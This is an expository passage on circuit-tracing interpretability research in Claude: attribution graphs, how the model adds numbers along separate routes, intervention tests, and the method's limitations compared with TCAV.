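The researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features. It resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it is trained to reproduce what the model's neurons compute from a layer's activation, rather than the activation itself. Replacing the neurons with these features lets the researchers trace how one feature affects another. For a given prompt, they draw an attribution graph, in which each arrow shows how much one feature contributes to another or to the answer.

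Circuit tracing calculates the strength of an arrow between two features by multiplying how active the first feature is by a derivative, the rate at which the second feature's input changes with the first feature. It therefore relies on sensitivities, as TCAV does. But it measures them between many pairs of components, not just from one concept to the output, and it takes into account how active each feature is.

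For the prompt "calc: 36+59=", the graph has two main routes to the answer. In one, features for numbers near 36 and near 60 lead to a feature for sums near 92. In the other, features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 lead to a feature for sums ending in 5. Combining these two results gives 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5.

The graph also contains features called lookup-table features, such as one that responds when the first number ends in 6 and the second in 9. Ameisen and colleagues explain why the model needs a step like this. A feature adds up contributions from the two numbers and becomes active if the total passes a threshold. Suppose a single feature were active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, which equal 5. The sums 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 combine the same four contributions in different pairs. If the first two totals pass the threshold, at least one of the other two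 must pass it as well, so the feature would also be active for a sum that isn't 5. A general feature for "the sum is 5" therefore needs an intermediate step. A TCAV score for "the sum is 5" could not provide this kind of explanation, because the explanation depends on how components work and not only on their effect on the output.

Most of these features have simple names, unlike the circles in the modular-addition network. An analyst could easily label sums by their last digit or approximate size and test both concepts with TCAV. She would be less likely to guess that the model computes them along separate paths and then combines them. Asking the model wouldn't have revealed this either. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude how it got 95, it described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. They suggest that the model learned to give this explanation by imitating explanations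 in its training text, separately from learning to add.

### Testing the graph on the real model

The graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers tested it by changing features in Claude itself. When they reversed the feature for "ends in 6", the whole last-digit route weakened, while the approximate-size route stayed mostly intact. The model then answered 98. It had kept the tens digit, but the last digit was now 8, as if the model had added the remaining 9 to itself (9 + 9 = 18).

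That result would be more convincing if the same reasoning had worked when Ameisen and colleagues reversed "ends in 9" instead. It predicts an answer of 92, because 6 + 6 = 12, but the model answered 91. They warn readers not to make too much of the exact digits. The experiments are better evidence for separate routes than for any detailed account of how the model computes the last digit.

A test outside ordinary sums is more convincing. The lookup feature for 6 and 9 also responded to an academic reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume came out in 1960, so to predict the year of volume 36, the model has to add 36 to 59, giving 1995. Replacing this feature with one for two numbers ending in 9 changed the predicted year from 1995 to 1998, as the lookup table implies. This shows that the feature does the same job in a very different context. An analyst who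 defined "addition" using examples with plus signs might never have tested journal references.

The same components can also have two effects at once. To complete "(4 + 5) * 3", the model has to compute 9 without giving it as the answer. Lindsey and colleagues found that the features for 4 + 5 push towards the answer 9, but when there are signs of multiplication, they also activate features that use the 9 to reach 27. A sensitivity adds up the effects along all the routes from a direction to a logit, so it would give only the net effect.

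### Where circuit tracing falls short

The researchers selected these examples from their successes. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and say that even the successful graphs capture only a small part of the model's mechanisms. Nanda and colleagues similarly note that their analysis of modular addition took a lot of manual work, even though the task was simple and a single circuit solved it.

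A graph can also misrepresent the model it is meant to explain. Ameisen and colleagues tested their replacement method on a smaller, 18-layer language model. Even with the largest set of features, the replacement model's most likely next word matched the original's for only 50% of test prompts. For individual prompts, they correct this by adding back the missing part of each activation as an error term. The outputs then match exactly, but the mechanisms may still differ, as they do in networks A and B. When Ameisen and colleagues made the same change in the original and replacement models, the effects were fairly similar one layer later, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but became less similar in later layers.

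The error terms at least show where something is missing, which TCAV does not. For a malware request written in scrambled capital letters, the part of the graph that covered the request was almost all error, so the researchers couldn't trace why the model refused.

Other gaps are harder to notice. The method holds the model's attention patterns fixed, so it can't explain why the model moves information from one place to another. When the researchers gave Claude a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traced the answer "B" back to option B in the question but didn't show how the model knew that 1945, the year listed there, was correct. The graphs also leave out inactive features by default. An engineer who used this method on an X-ray without a hospital tag would find nothing about tags in the graph, even if the network relied on them whenever they appeared.

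Choosing the prompt therefore raises some of the same problems as choosing the concept. In all of these studies, people decided that addition was worth explaining, which features belonged together, and what to call each group. Even reasonable choices can hide something. For example, a feature that the researchers label "sums near 92" may respond to other things on prompts they haven't looked at.

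The choice of components is also open to dispute. Kantamneni and Tegmark described addition in language models as a version of the Clock, with separate calculations for different remainders. Ameisen and colleagues found some features in Claude that fit this description and others, such as one for numbers that begin with 95, that do not. They say their features may not be the simplest way to divide up the computation. Sharkey and colleagues argue more generally that current methods for breaking networks into parts lack solid theoretical foundations.

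Outside researchers can now look for such problems themselves, though not in Claude, whose weights are not public. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced software that produces attribution graphs for open-weight models. It is still unclear how much the approach can achieve. Barez and colleagues write in their 2026 survey that mechanistic methods may not be suitable or sufficient for the most serious failures that existing methods handle badly.

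Lindsey and colleagues see their method mainly as a way to discover hypotheses, and they expect discovery to be the hardest part of explaining a capable model. Once someone has a hypothesis, they say, simpler tools such as linear probes may be enough to test it. For example, suppose an analyst wants to know whether another language model also separates a sum's last digit from its approximate size. She can label some sums, find a vector for each property, and remove one vector at a time to see whether the model gets only the corresponding part of the answer wrong.
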